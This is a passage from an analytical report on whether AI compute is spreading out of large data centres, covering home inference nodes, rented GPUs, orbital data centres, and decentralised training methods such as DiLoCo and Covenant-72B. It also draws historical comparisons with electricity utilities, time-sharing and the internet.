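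Rich Brown, an energy researcher formerly at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, pointed to the local grid as a constraint. Utilities count on households using power at different times. Several houses may share a transformer that couldn't supply all their peaks at once, so the street may lack spare capacity even when each house has some. Nodes that run day and night would add demand during hours when use is normally low, and could create new peaks.

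SPAN responds that it can slow the nodes or move their work when the grid is under strain. That could work if these strains are rare and don't affect a whole region at once. In a new development, the utility could install larger transformers from the start, but the project would lose some of its cost advantage.

Satyanarayanan warned that a collection of nodes would perform badly if SPAN simply gave it the same work as a data centre. The reported hardware supports this warning. According to ESS News, a gigabit switch connects the equipment in each node, and a gigabit link carries about 125 megabytes a second, thousands of times less than a GPU reads from its own memory. A model spread over several houses would spend most of its time waiting for data. SPAN therefore wants requests that one node can answer alone. Satyanarayanan also suspects that SPAN has underestimated the cost of repairs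 and of moving work between nodes, although he is convinced that the technology is feasible and useful.

Batching is less of a problem for SPAN than for the owner of a private card, because SPAN's software can pool requests from many customers and send a full batch to each node. Commercially, each node is part of a data centre, even though it sits at a house. The nodes may suit open-weight models best, because a developer that keeps its parameters secret might hesitate to store them in a homeowner's side yard, even with the tamper-evident enclosures and revocable credentials that Rao and Lander describe.

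The nodes are still easy to locate, since SPAN knows their addresses and they are all in the United States. Keeping commercial servers in private homes is unusual, but it doesn't remove them from any government's jurisdiction.

The home-solar firm Sunrun is planning a pilot similar to SPAN's on its network of solar panels and batteries (Martucci, July 2026, *Sunrun 'distributed data center' pilot taps its home solar and battery network*). In Britain, Heata has already put servers in about 100 homes, where the waste heat warms the household's water. Its servers do general cloud computing, so they show that people will host servers at home but provide little evidence of demand for AI there.

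### Phones, personal computers and cars

On-device AI already runs on a very large number of phones and computers. Their combined capacity is hard to use for anything else, since phones have small batteries and cannot shed much heat. Personal computers with gaming cards have more usable computing power. By rated specifications, about five RTX 5090 gaming cards equal one H100 data-centre chip in 16-bit arithmetic.

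Manufacturers and shops may know who bought a computer, but they can't tell whether its owner plays games on it or runs a language model. Once the owner has downloaded an open-weight model, the computer can run it without an internet connection. Private computers are therefore the hardest hardware in this section for an authority to observe, although each has little computing power.

Cars with driver-assistance systems also run AI models on board, because a car can't wait for a distant server before it brakes. In October 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, suggested that parked cars could do other inference, and that 100 million cars supplying a kilowatt each would provide 100 gigawatts. Tesla had delivered fewer than 10 million cars by then and was not running such a service. The cars in such a fleet would be easy to trace through their number plates and their mobile connections to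 the manufacturer.

### Rented GPUs

Online marketplaces let people rent out GPUs that would otherwise sit idle some of the time. Vast.ai connects customers with hosts that range from hobbyists to data centres, and Salad pays the owners of gaming computers for their idle hours. The number of computers these services advertise is a poor measure of capacity, because a registered computer may be switched off or busy with a game. Many of the GPUs on offer are also in ordinary data centres.

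A marketplace can see its hosts' network addresses and usually has their payment details, so an authority with power over the company could start with its records. Those records may mislead, because a host can route its traffic through another country and some marketplaces, such as Akash, pay in cryptocurrency. The customer, the host and the marketplace may also be in three different countries. Unlike a SPAN node, a rented GPU can therefore be hard to locate as well as hard to assign to one jurisdiction.

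### Data centres in orbit

Plans for AI hardware in space are far larger than anything now flying. According to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*, a SpaceX rocket has carried an experimental Google satellite with four of Google's TPU chips. The chips will answer simple requests while researchers study how space affects them. The start-up Cowboy Space wants to build a rocket that can carry five racks of Nvidia chips, and another start-up, Starcloud, is valued at $2.3 billion.

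SpaceX's plan is the largest. PJ Media's *Waste Not, Want Not* (2026), an opinion column, reports that American regulators have approved up to a million satellites and that launches should begin in 2027. Each satellite would carry 72 GPUs. The column repeats a SpaceX enthusiast's estimate that launching a gigawatt of this hardware would cost $1.3 billion, compared with $30 billion to $50 billion for the chips. The estimate assumes a launch price of $100 per kilogram, which SpaceX has not reached. At $3,000 per kilogram, a more typical price for its Falcon 9 rocket, the launches would cost $39 billion, about as much as the chips.

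Satellites are among the easiest hardware to locate, because radar can track them and their operators need licences for radio frequencies. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. A satellite registered in the United States would therefore remain under American law, but no inspector could visit it to count the chips.

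## Can a leading model be trained on scattered machines?

A single cabinet on the wall of a house can answer a request, but training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, all adjusting the same parameters. Training methods published since 2023 have weakened engineers' long-held assumption that those chips must share a building. By March 2026 a group of independent contributors had trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, using about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025.

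### Why training seemed to need one building

The simplest way to divide training is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. For every batch of training text, each group processes its share and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change. The groups then exchange and average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way. No group can start the next batch until this exchange ends.

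Epoch AI worked out how long the exchanges would take over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. Its example was a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. If each number in the gradient takes up 32 bits, and each machine has to send its own gradient and receive the average, then:

- Time per update = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days
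- Number of updates = 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000
- Total time = 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

Faster chips wouldn't help, because this is only the time spent sending data. Links inside a data centre are much faster. *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), by Alexander Long of the start-up Pluralis, puts them at about 500 gigabits a second, compared with 200 megabits over the internet.

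### DiLoCo: exchanging updates less often

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Its main idea is that each group of machines trains alone for many steps before it contacts the others. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure, which repeats these steps:

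1. Every group starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each group trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data. Group m ends with parameters θₘ.
3. Each group calculates how far its copy has moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The groups average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M, where M is the number of groups.
5. An "outer" update uses Δ to change the shared parameters, and every group receives the result.

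Suppose one parameter starts at 2.00 and two groups finish their local steps with values of 1.90 and 1.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. The simplest outer update subtracts that average and gives 1.92, the mean of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds falls a little further. The DeepMind team found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

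With 500 local steps per round, the groups exchange data 500 times less often, which cuts the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to about ten. More local steps would save more time, but the copies of the model diverge while they train separately, which lowers quality. Charles and colleagues found that this loss was smaller for larger models, which is encouraging for training very large ones this way.

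DiLoCo alone still needs too much bandwidth for home connections. Charles and colleagues simulated the training of a 671-billion-parameter model to estimate the bandwidth at which the chips would spend at least half their time computing. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits a second. DiLoCo with 300 local steps needed 1.7, which is almost 200 times less but still about 28 times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

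*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes an independent replication of the method outside Google, which included training across machines in three countries. In the main comparison, on a small model of 150 million parameters, eight groups matched a strong conventionally trained model only at the end of 88,000 steps. They learned more slowly at the start, and adding groups didn't speed up early learning, whereas it would in ordinary training.

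### Sending less data, and sending it during training

The machines can also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contributors to the 72-billion-parameter model did this. For every block of 4,096 differences, a machine sent only the 64 largest. It rounded each one to 2 bits and added 12 bits for its position in the block. Sending 64 values of 14 bits instead of 4,096 values of 32 bits made the message 146 times smaller.

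Dropping the other 4,032 values would lose a lot of information, so the machine stores whatever it didn't send, reduces it by 5 per cent, and adds it to the differences in the next round. This technique is called error feedback. If a parameter needs a small change in the same direction every round, the unsent changes add up until they are large enough to send.

Covenant's machines also took 30 local steps between exchanges, so overall they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. The same reduction would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to a little over one year, provided each machine has to receive only one combined update per round.

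DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, reduces bandwidth further by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round. The machines keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. Epoch AI estimates that the method cuts bandwidth by a factor of about 100 when the machines also round each value to 4 bits.

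Both versions of DiLoCo still make every group wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. In this system, a central program collects updates from the groups that are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time, and continues without the rest. It gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more text. A group that fails can rejoin later with an up-to-date copy of the model.

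The Google team tested the system by simulating chip failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. A conventional system that can continue on fewer chips after a failure spent 58 per cent of the cluster's time on useful work, while eight decoupled groups achieved 88 per cent. Models of 5 billion parameters trained in the two ways had almost the same average score on text benchmarks, 69.7 and 69.8.

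Other tests come closer to using whatever hardware is available. One combined two types of Google's TPU chips that ran at different speeds. Waiting for every group wasted 16 per cent of the computing time. Never waiting wasted none but produced a much worse model, and the brief wait recovered nearly all the lost quality. In another test, a run that could sometimes use four times its basic number of groups finished in 62 per cent of the usual time.

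These results come from models of at most 9 billion parameters, and the actual hardware was about a thousand chips rather than a million. The system also depends on one central program, so it is distributed rather than decentralised. It seems best suited to a company such as Google that wants to use older or temporarily idle chips in several of its own data centres.

### Splitting the model between machines

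In all these methods, each group must hold the entire model. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the machine stores gradients and other records as well as the parameters. A 72-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.15 terabytes. This is why each Covenant contributor was expected to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-centre chips with about 1.4 terabytes of memory in total. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes could train a model of only about 2 billion parameters by itself.

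Smaller machines can take part if they form a chain in which each holds a few of the model's layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Each machine passes its intermediate results to the next, and the corrections travel back along the chain. The machines have to communicate during every batch, so DiLoCo's long gaps between exchanges don't help inside the chain.

Larger models make this easier, however. If the layers become ten times wider, the data passing between machines increases about tenfold, but the calculation increases about a hundredfold, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Long reported that researchers had trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way over 200-megabit connections at roughly half the normal speed. Several machines also need to hold the same layers, because otherwise one owner switching off a computer could interrupt the training.

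Pluralis has since found a way to compress the data passing between layers by up to 100 times, according to Epoch AI, and has used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer by a supporter of decentralised training, reports that Pluralis did another training run of that size in June 2026 on thousands of GPUs, from high-end machines to gaming computers. The article doesn't give the amount of training data or any test results, so the run is better evidence that very different machines can work together than that the resulting model is any good.

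### Reinforcement learning

Scattered machines are better suited to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that developers use to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so each machine needs only a copy of the model and can send back text, which takes very little bandwidth.

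The new parameters still have to reach every machine. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep working with a version that is two to five updates old while the latest one downloads. Prime Intellect used this method to make INTELLECT-2, an improved version of the open-weight model QwQ-32B, with help from more than 800 nodes. The scattered inference machines used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the parameters.

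It's unclear how much this improved the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B itself, although the cause may have been a more general problem with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### What scattered training costs in quality

Several copies of a model that train separately learn less from the same data than one copy trained on all of it. Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training by measuring loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 per cent higher for a model with 35 million parameters but only 1.1 per cent higher for one with 2.4 billion.

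Making up a 1.1 per cent difference in loss would take about 25 per cent more compute, on the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, because loss falls so slowly as models grow. Epoch AI estimated a larger penalty for going from one copy to eight, equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5, which wastes a third of it. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI's starting point was DiLoCo with a single copy, which does slightly better than ordinary training.

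Epoch AI then extended the estimate to 10,000 nodes. If every eightfold increase in the number of copies multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, then 10,000 copies (about 8^4.4) need about 6 times as much compute (1.5^4.4). Epoch calls this calculation naive, and it extrapolates far beyond eight copies. Several machines could also share one copy, so 10,000 machines might hold fewer than 10,000 copies.

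The true figure for a leading model could be higher or lower than 6. With two copies, DiLoCo produced slightly lower loss than ordinary training at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, so the penalty can disappear as models grow. But with four copies, the penalty was about 0.3 per cent at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters. It may have stopped shrinking, or the team may have chosen worse settings for the larger model, which it tuned less thoroughly.

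### The largest runs so far

The table compares Llama 2, which Meta trained in the ordinary way and released in 2023, with three models trained over the internet. The compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token, a standard approximation. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
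|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B (centralised) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Consilience, by the start-up Nous Research, shows that a large training run over the internet doesn't guarantee a capable model. Covenant-72B, which was also trained in a decentralised run, did much better. It roughly matched Llama 2, a strong open-weight model from almost three years earlier, with less compute. However, Llama 2 did better on some tests, and Covenant's developers had newer training data.

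Covenant also let anyone with suitable hardware contribute, whereas INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants. Strangers might submit useless or harmful updates, so a validator program tested a sample of updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also checked that contributors had trained on their assigned data. At least 70 contributors took part over the run, up to 20 at a time, and the Bittensor blockchain handled coordination and rewards.

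The contributors' hardware was closer to a data centre than to a home computer, and their internet connections may have been too. Lidin and colleagues report that downloads were limited to 500 megabits a second and that each exchange took 70 seconds. But each contributor had to download nineteen others' updates, each about 2 gigabytes at the compression described above, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. The true speed was probably around eight times higher, unless the limit applied to each of a contributor's eight GPUs separately.

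The company 0G Labs (2026) claims a larger record in a press release. It said that it had already trained a model of 107 billion parameters in July 2025, over ordinary internet connections and with 357 times the communication efficiency of standard methods.

The research behind the claim is much more limited. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, used 160 GPUs and slowed the connections between them to 1 gigabit a second to imitate a poor network. They trained the model for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and didn't report a finished model. The 357-fold speedup is relative to ordinary training, which processed only about ten tokens a second on the same slowed network.

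The loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training, which suggests a larger effect on quality than the negligible one Qi and colleagues describe. The higher loss is roughly equivalent to choosing each next token from 67 equally likely options instead of 49. At the reported speed of 3,728 tokens a second, training on a trillion tokens would take eight and a half years. The experiment is useful evidence that the method can handle a model of this size, but it isn't comparable to the completed training of Covenant-72B. In March 2026, 0G Labs said it had begun to retrain the model publicly and would release the result.

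### Can decentralised training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs of any kind. But the compute in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for leading models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

- Years to catch up = log(1,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5

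Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which corresponds to a roughly 2,000-fold starting gap. Either way, decentralised training would catch up around 2031.

Compute grew much more slowly between the two best-documented runs. Covenant-72B used eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report appeared 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold a year, the same as Epoch AI's rate for leading models, so on this evidence the gap isn't closing. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but Epoch's rate of 20-fold a year is also high largely because the first projects were so small.

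Epoch AI thinks the techniques could probably be combined to train a frontier model, but it doubts that small companies can collect enough hardware. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To do that in 100 days at the speed Covenant achieved, a project would need about 14,000 contributors, each with eight B200s. It would need up to six times as many if the quality penalty is as large as in Epoch's naive calculation. Covenant's method of sharing updates would also have to change, because no contributor could download 14,000 updates every 20 minutes.

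Epoch AI used Folding@home to estimate how much hardware people might offer. At its peak, the project performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough in theory to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, released in 2023. Long gives a peak of 1.2 × 10^18, which would halve the total, and real training would use only part of the theoretical speed.

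Today's volunteers would have faster hardware. If they matched Folding@home's peak of 280,000 GPUs and every one were an RTX 5090, the total would be about 56,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than 20 times the project's actual peak computing power but only about 4 per cent of Colossus 2's.

Paying contributors could attract much more. Epoch AI valued the equipment and sites of the Bitcoin network, whose operators earn cryptocurrency for their computing work, at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin chips can't train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much investment a decentralised network can attract. Contributors to an AI network would also need a source of income, and those with good chips could rent them out for other work.

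From the two examples, Epoch AI inferred that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and concluded that their growth could continue for three to six years. That seems too long. At 20-fold growth a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. Three to six years fits growth of fourfold a year, which is the rate at which the gap closes. Epoch's estimate would therefore make sense only if the supply of willing hardware also grew about fivefold a year. Otherwise, decentralised training would run short of hardware well before it caught up.

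### The advocates' case

Supporters of decentralised training draw a more optimistic conclusion from much of the same evidence. Long argued that volunteer projects are the wrong comparison, since Folding@home's peak computing power was about a hundredth of what Meta alone planned to buy in 2024. He thought Bitcoin was a better one, since it used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times as much as Meta's planned chips. He thought that if a network could pay for AI training as Bitcoin pays for mining, it could assemble more compute than any company and therefore train the best models.

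Long and Epoch AI differ mainly in how they measure Bitcoin. Measured by electricity, Bitcoin mining is about 14 times the size of Colossus 2, but measured by investment it is smaller than that one site. AI hardware costs around 20 times as much per watt as Bitcoin mining hardware, so the same investment would buy an AI network with only a fraction of Bitcoin's power. Investment seems the better measure for a network that has to buy new chips, though electricity would be more relevant if contributors already owned suitable ones.

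The most capable decentralised model so far was trained on expensive data-centre chips, and the 2026 run that included gaming computers produced a model one-ninth the size. The Fair Observer article argues that decentralised training will eventually catch up, citing Epoch AI's growth rates. It also notes that earlier predictions of failure, first on feasibility and then on cost and scale, proved wrong. Many people own gaming computers, and the article emphasises that these machines are already paid for and don't need a data centre's cooling. Those low costs would help.

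The article's argument about specialised models is more convincing. A group that wants a model for biology or materials science may need only enough expertise, data and compute for its own field, without having to match the largest companies. Epoch AI also expects decentralised models to remain important even as they lag behind the leading ones, partly because better algorithms and chips let developers do more with the same budget. Such models could fall outside rules that depend on finding large data centres.

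### Companies that link their own sites

A large company can spread training over great distances without relying on volunteers or the public internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how it might do so with sites totalling 10 gigawatts, about eight times the power of Colossus 2's computing equipment. Few places could supply that much electricity, but many existing power stations have some to spare. The example links 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each site is near a gas power station with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity.

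The company could use ordinary data parallelism, in which the sites exchange data after every batch. Epoch AI imagines a model of 72 trillion parameters trained on batches of 1.1 billion tokens, with each batch taking just under five seconds to process. Each exchange should take less than a quarter of a second, so that a 100-day run takes at most five days longer. A signal would travel the length of the network in about 24 milliseconds. Most of the exchange time would be spent sending the data, even at 6 petabits a second, which is 100 million times the speed of the home connection in Epoch AI's other example.

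Such a network would cost about $410 million ($290 million to lay the fibre and $120 million for switches). That is less than 1 per cent of the estimated $90 billion cost of building the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion. In about 100 days, the sites could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Nobody has tried anything this large, but Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

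Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get the power. Long links can fail, each site may need permits from different authorities, and a future training method might require more communication than the fibre could carry. But the long wait for large grid connections could lead companies to choose several sites instead, and utilities may be reluctant to build for one enormous customer that could go bankrupt. Epoch AI expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and several linked sites for anything above 10 gigawatts.

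A network like this would spread the hardware out but wouldn't hide it. One company would own or control every site, and it would need contracts with utilities and permission to lay cables across several states. Epoch AI warns that its satellite searches may miss data centres smaller than 100 megawatts, but the smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts.

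## Do electricity, time-sharing and the internet show where AI compute is heading?

Developers can already train and run AI models on scattered hardware, but they still do most of this work in large data centres. To predict whether that will change, forecasters often compare AI compute with electricity, earlier computers or the internet, which all spread until people hardly thought about them. For each comparison, it helps to ask where production took place, where people used the product, and what made production move.

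### Electricity

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station, which opened in New York in 1882, was the first plant to produce and distribute electricity commercially, according to *Electric Light and Power*. Private generators sold better at first. By 1886 Edison's company had installed 58 central stations, each supplying many customers, and 702 isolated plants, each supplying only one.

American factories took decades to switch to electric motors. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that these motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57 per cent.

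In *The Big Switch* (2008), Nicholas Carr argued that companies would give up their own computing equipment for services delivered over the internet, much as factories had given up their own generators. The change in the factories was more gradual than this suggests. On Devine's figures, the capacity of motors running on factories' own electricity more than doubled, from about 3 million horsepower in 1909 to 6.7 million in 1919, while the capacity of those running on utilities' electricity grew fivefold, from about 1.7 million to 8.9 million.

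The utilities gained their lead by winning most of the new demand. Devine explains that few manufacturers would write off equipment that still worked, whereas a firm building a new factory could plan it around bought power. Many small firms couldn't afford a power plant. Some utilities also made it easier to switch. From 1905, for example, Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and installed them for free.

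Meanwhile, electric motors were spreading through the factory. One large motor gave way to a motor for each group of machines, and eventually to the separate motors for each machine that Weiser described. Separate motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity as one motor for the group, because each had to meet its own machine's peak. Motors, unlike generators, were cheap enough to leave idle for much of the day. Manufacturers accepted the extra capacity because they could now arrange the machines in the order of the work. An engineer reported in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent.

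Homes were slow to adopt electricity too. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian David (1990) notes that only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, and that reaching half took roughly two more decades. He used the comparison with electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. Computers, like electric motors, might raise productivity only after decades of reorganisation.

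### Why large power stations were cheaper

A power station must be large enough for the moment of highest demand, and its owner pays for that capacity all day. Engineers measure how well customers use it with the load factor:

- Load factor = average load ÷ maximum load

Suppose a factory uses 100 kilowatts for ten hours during the day, and a group of homes uses 100 kilowatts for six hours in the evening. Each kilowatt of generating capacity costs 10 cents a day, whether or not anyone uses it.

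| | Capacity needed | Electricity per day | Load factor | Capacity cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory alone | 100 kW | 1,000 kWh | 42% | 1.0 cent |
| Homes alone | 100 kW | 600 kWh | 25% | 1.7 cents |
| Shared station | 100 kW | 1,600 kWh | 67% | 0.6 cents |

The shared station is cheaper for both because their peaks come at different times, a pattern engineers call diversity of demand. Real peaks overlap more than these, but the effect is still large. *The electric city* (Platt, 1991) describes a 1910 survey of a block of Chicago apartments. The households' separate peaks added up to about three times the most they ever used at once.

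Some customers were much more valuable to electricity companies than others. *The Development Of The Central Station*, an 1898 lecture printed in Scientific American Supplement, gave load factors of about 7 per cent for a small fancy-goods shop, 25 per cent for a large dry-goods store and 48 per cent for an all-night restaurant. The lecturer argued that steady users should pay less per unit, since the company had to invest the same amount whether a customer used the capacity for 100 hours a year or 3,000.

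Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, based his business on this principle. He linked the city's grid to a suburban one in 1907 and sought out large industrial customers. According to Platt, the suburban system reached a load factor of 65 to 70 per cent, compared with 40 to 42 per cent in the city. Its average cost per kilowatt-hour fell by 26 per cent between 1907 and 1909, although more efficient power stations also contributed.

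Two inventions made stations on this scale practical. Alternating current could travel long distances without heavy losses, and steam turbines became cheaper per unit of power as they got larger. Even so, distribution remained expensive in thinly populated areas. Insull's suburban company lost 38 per cent of its electricity between the station and customers' meters in 1907, and still lost 27 per cent in 1912. A factory that generated its own power avoided most of that loss, but it had to pay for capacity that stood idle at night.

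Platt argues that large regional monopolies were not inevitable, and that business decisions, public policy and consumers' preferences, as well as cost, helped to produce them. Hughes (1983), in *Networks of power*, compares Chicago with London, where local politics preserved many small electricity companies long after larger stations had become practical.

Rooftop solar panels have since brought some production back to the home. Small solar systems generated about 2 per cent of American electricity in 2024. A large solar farm produces electricity more cheaply, but it may be paid only 4 or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses its own solar power avoids a retail price of around 17 cents, which includes delivery, so home production can save money even when it is less efficient. Most of these households still rely on the grid at night, and the utility knows where their panels are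 because it has to approve the connection.

### The computer utility

In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that "computing may someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system. Computers then cost far too much for one person to own. Time-sharing, then under development, let many people use one computer from separate terminals. The computer served other users while one paused to think or type, so it benefited from diversity of demand over seconds rather than over a day. By the mid-1960s each of MIT's two time-shared computers could serve about 30 people at once.

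In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, MIT professor Martin Greenberger (1964) made the fullest early comparison between computing and electricity. He wrote that computation, like electricity, can't be stored, so a supplier must have enough capacity for the busiest moment. He also expected the programs that ran such a service to be very expensive. He concluded that one or two giant firms would probably dominate the industry if private companies ran it. Unlike electricity companies, these firms could use existing telephone lines instead of building their own distribution networks.

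Greenberger also reported that switching between users and moving their programs in and out of memory could make computing several times more expensive than a simple estimate suggested. He thought a new generation of computers might almost eliminate this extra cost. Douglas Parkhill's *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966) developed the idea of computing as a utility further and considered public, private, government and community ownership.

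In 1967 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that within 20 years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant, according to Infostory's *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016). By 1987 large companies owned more computers than ever, many of them on employees' desks.

The forecast relied on economies of scale that didn't last. In the 1960s many engineers accepted Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that a computer's power rose with the square of its price. A computer costing ten times as much would do a hundred times the work, or ten times as much per dollar. Intel introduced its first microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, in 1971, and mass production of these chips later made small computers cheaper per calculation than large ones.

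A low purchase price also made idle time unimportant. A personal computer costing $3,000 and lasting five years cost its owner about $1.64 a day. That was reasonable even for an hour's use, and the owner didn't have to rent a terminal or wait for a busy shared computer. A mainframe could do far more, but most people who wanted to write letters or keep accounts had no use for the extra speed. Computing therefore moved to where the users were.

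Some computing later moved back to distant, shared computers. Search engines, email and online shops needed data that many people could share, and faster connections made distant computers convenient again. In 2006 Amazon began renting out virtual machines, programs that each behave like a separate computer while sharing a physical server. A shop that was busy only in December could rent extra capacity for that month instead of owning it all year. The provider could rent the same capacity to other customers in other months, much as Insull had sold power to factories by day and homes by night.

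Drucker was mostly right about large data centres, but about two decades too early. Users still kept their own computers when those centres arrived. A modern phone does far more computing than a 1960s terminal did, and it often shares an application's work with a distant server.

### The internet

Packet switching, the method that carries data over the internet, divides a message into small packets that can travel by different routes. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, proposed a packet-switched network that could survive a nuclear attack on many of its parts. ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, was instead meant mainly to let researchers use expensive computers at other institutions, which made it a natural extension of time-sharing.

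Packet switching lets traffic avoid a broken link, but companies still build most links in the same places. Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents, and many pass through the same narrow seas because those routes are short. Networks also tend to meet at large exchanges, where one connection can reach hundreds of other networks. When several cables in the Red Sea broke in September 2025, Microsoft's cloud traffic between Asia and Europe slowed as it took longer routes. The network survived the damage, as Baran had intended, but the delay showed how much traffic had depended on the Red Sea cables.

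Cloud services, which store data and run applications, are similarly concentrated. People use them from billions of devices, but a few providers own much of the underlying hardware. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that began in its US-EAST-1 region, a group of data centres in northern Virginia, showed how far the effects can spread.

A software error caused the outage. DynamoDB, a database service, depends on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Several copies of an Amazon program kept these addresses up to date. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as part of a routine clean-up. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that this left an empty entry for DynamoDB in the region, so computers that looked up the service could no longer find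 it.

Other services, including the one that starts new virtual machines, failed because they relied on the database (InfoQ, 2025). According to Vonng, a blog that translated and annotated Amazon's report, the database errors lasted just under three hours, but customers couldn't start new virtual machines for about eight hours, and the whole incident lasted 14 and a half hours.

The effects reached well beyond Virginia. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of other websites and apps failed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. According to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*, the monitoring service Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of problems at 3,500 organisations. One person may have sent several reports, so this figure is not a count of the people affected.

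Amazon had spread the region's hardware over many buildings, but that gave no protection against a fault in the software they shared. Similarly, if SPAN put 80,000 cabinets on the walls of houses, a fault in the program that assigns their work could stop them all at once. Spreading out the hardware protects against a fire or a local power cut, but guarding against a fault in shared software requires separate control systems.

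### Where AI differs from electricity

Electricity is the same product whoever generates it, so a factory owner in 1910 could choose between buying a generator and buying from the utility mostly on cost and convenience. But someone who owns an AI chip often can't run an equally good model on it, because many leading developers offer their best models only as a service. This keeps some AI computing in large data centres, even for customers who could afford their own hardware.

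AI providers can also refuse a request and keep a record of it. An electric utility measures how much power a customer uses but doesn't approve each use. Greenberger expected computer utilities to build up detailed data on people's purchases and other activities, and to earn money by selling it. Someone who wants to avoid refusals or records has a reason to run an open-weight model at home, even if a data centre could produce the same answer more cheaply.

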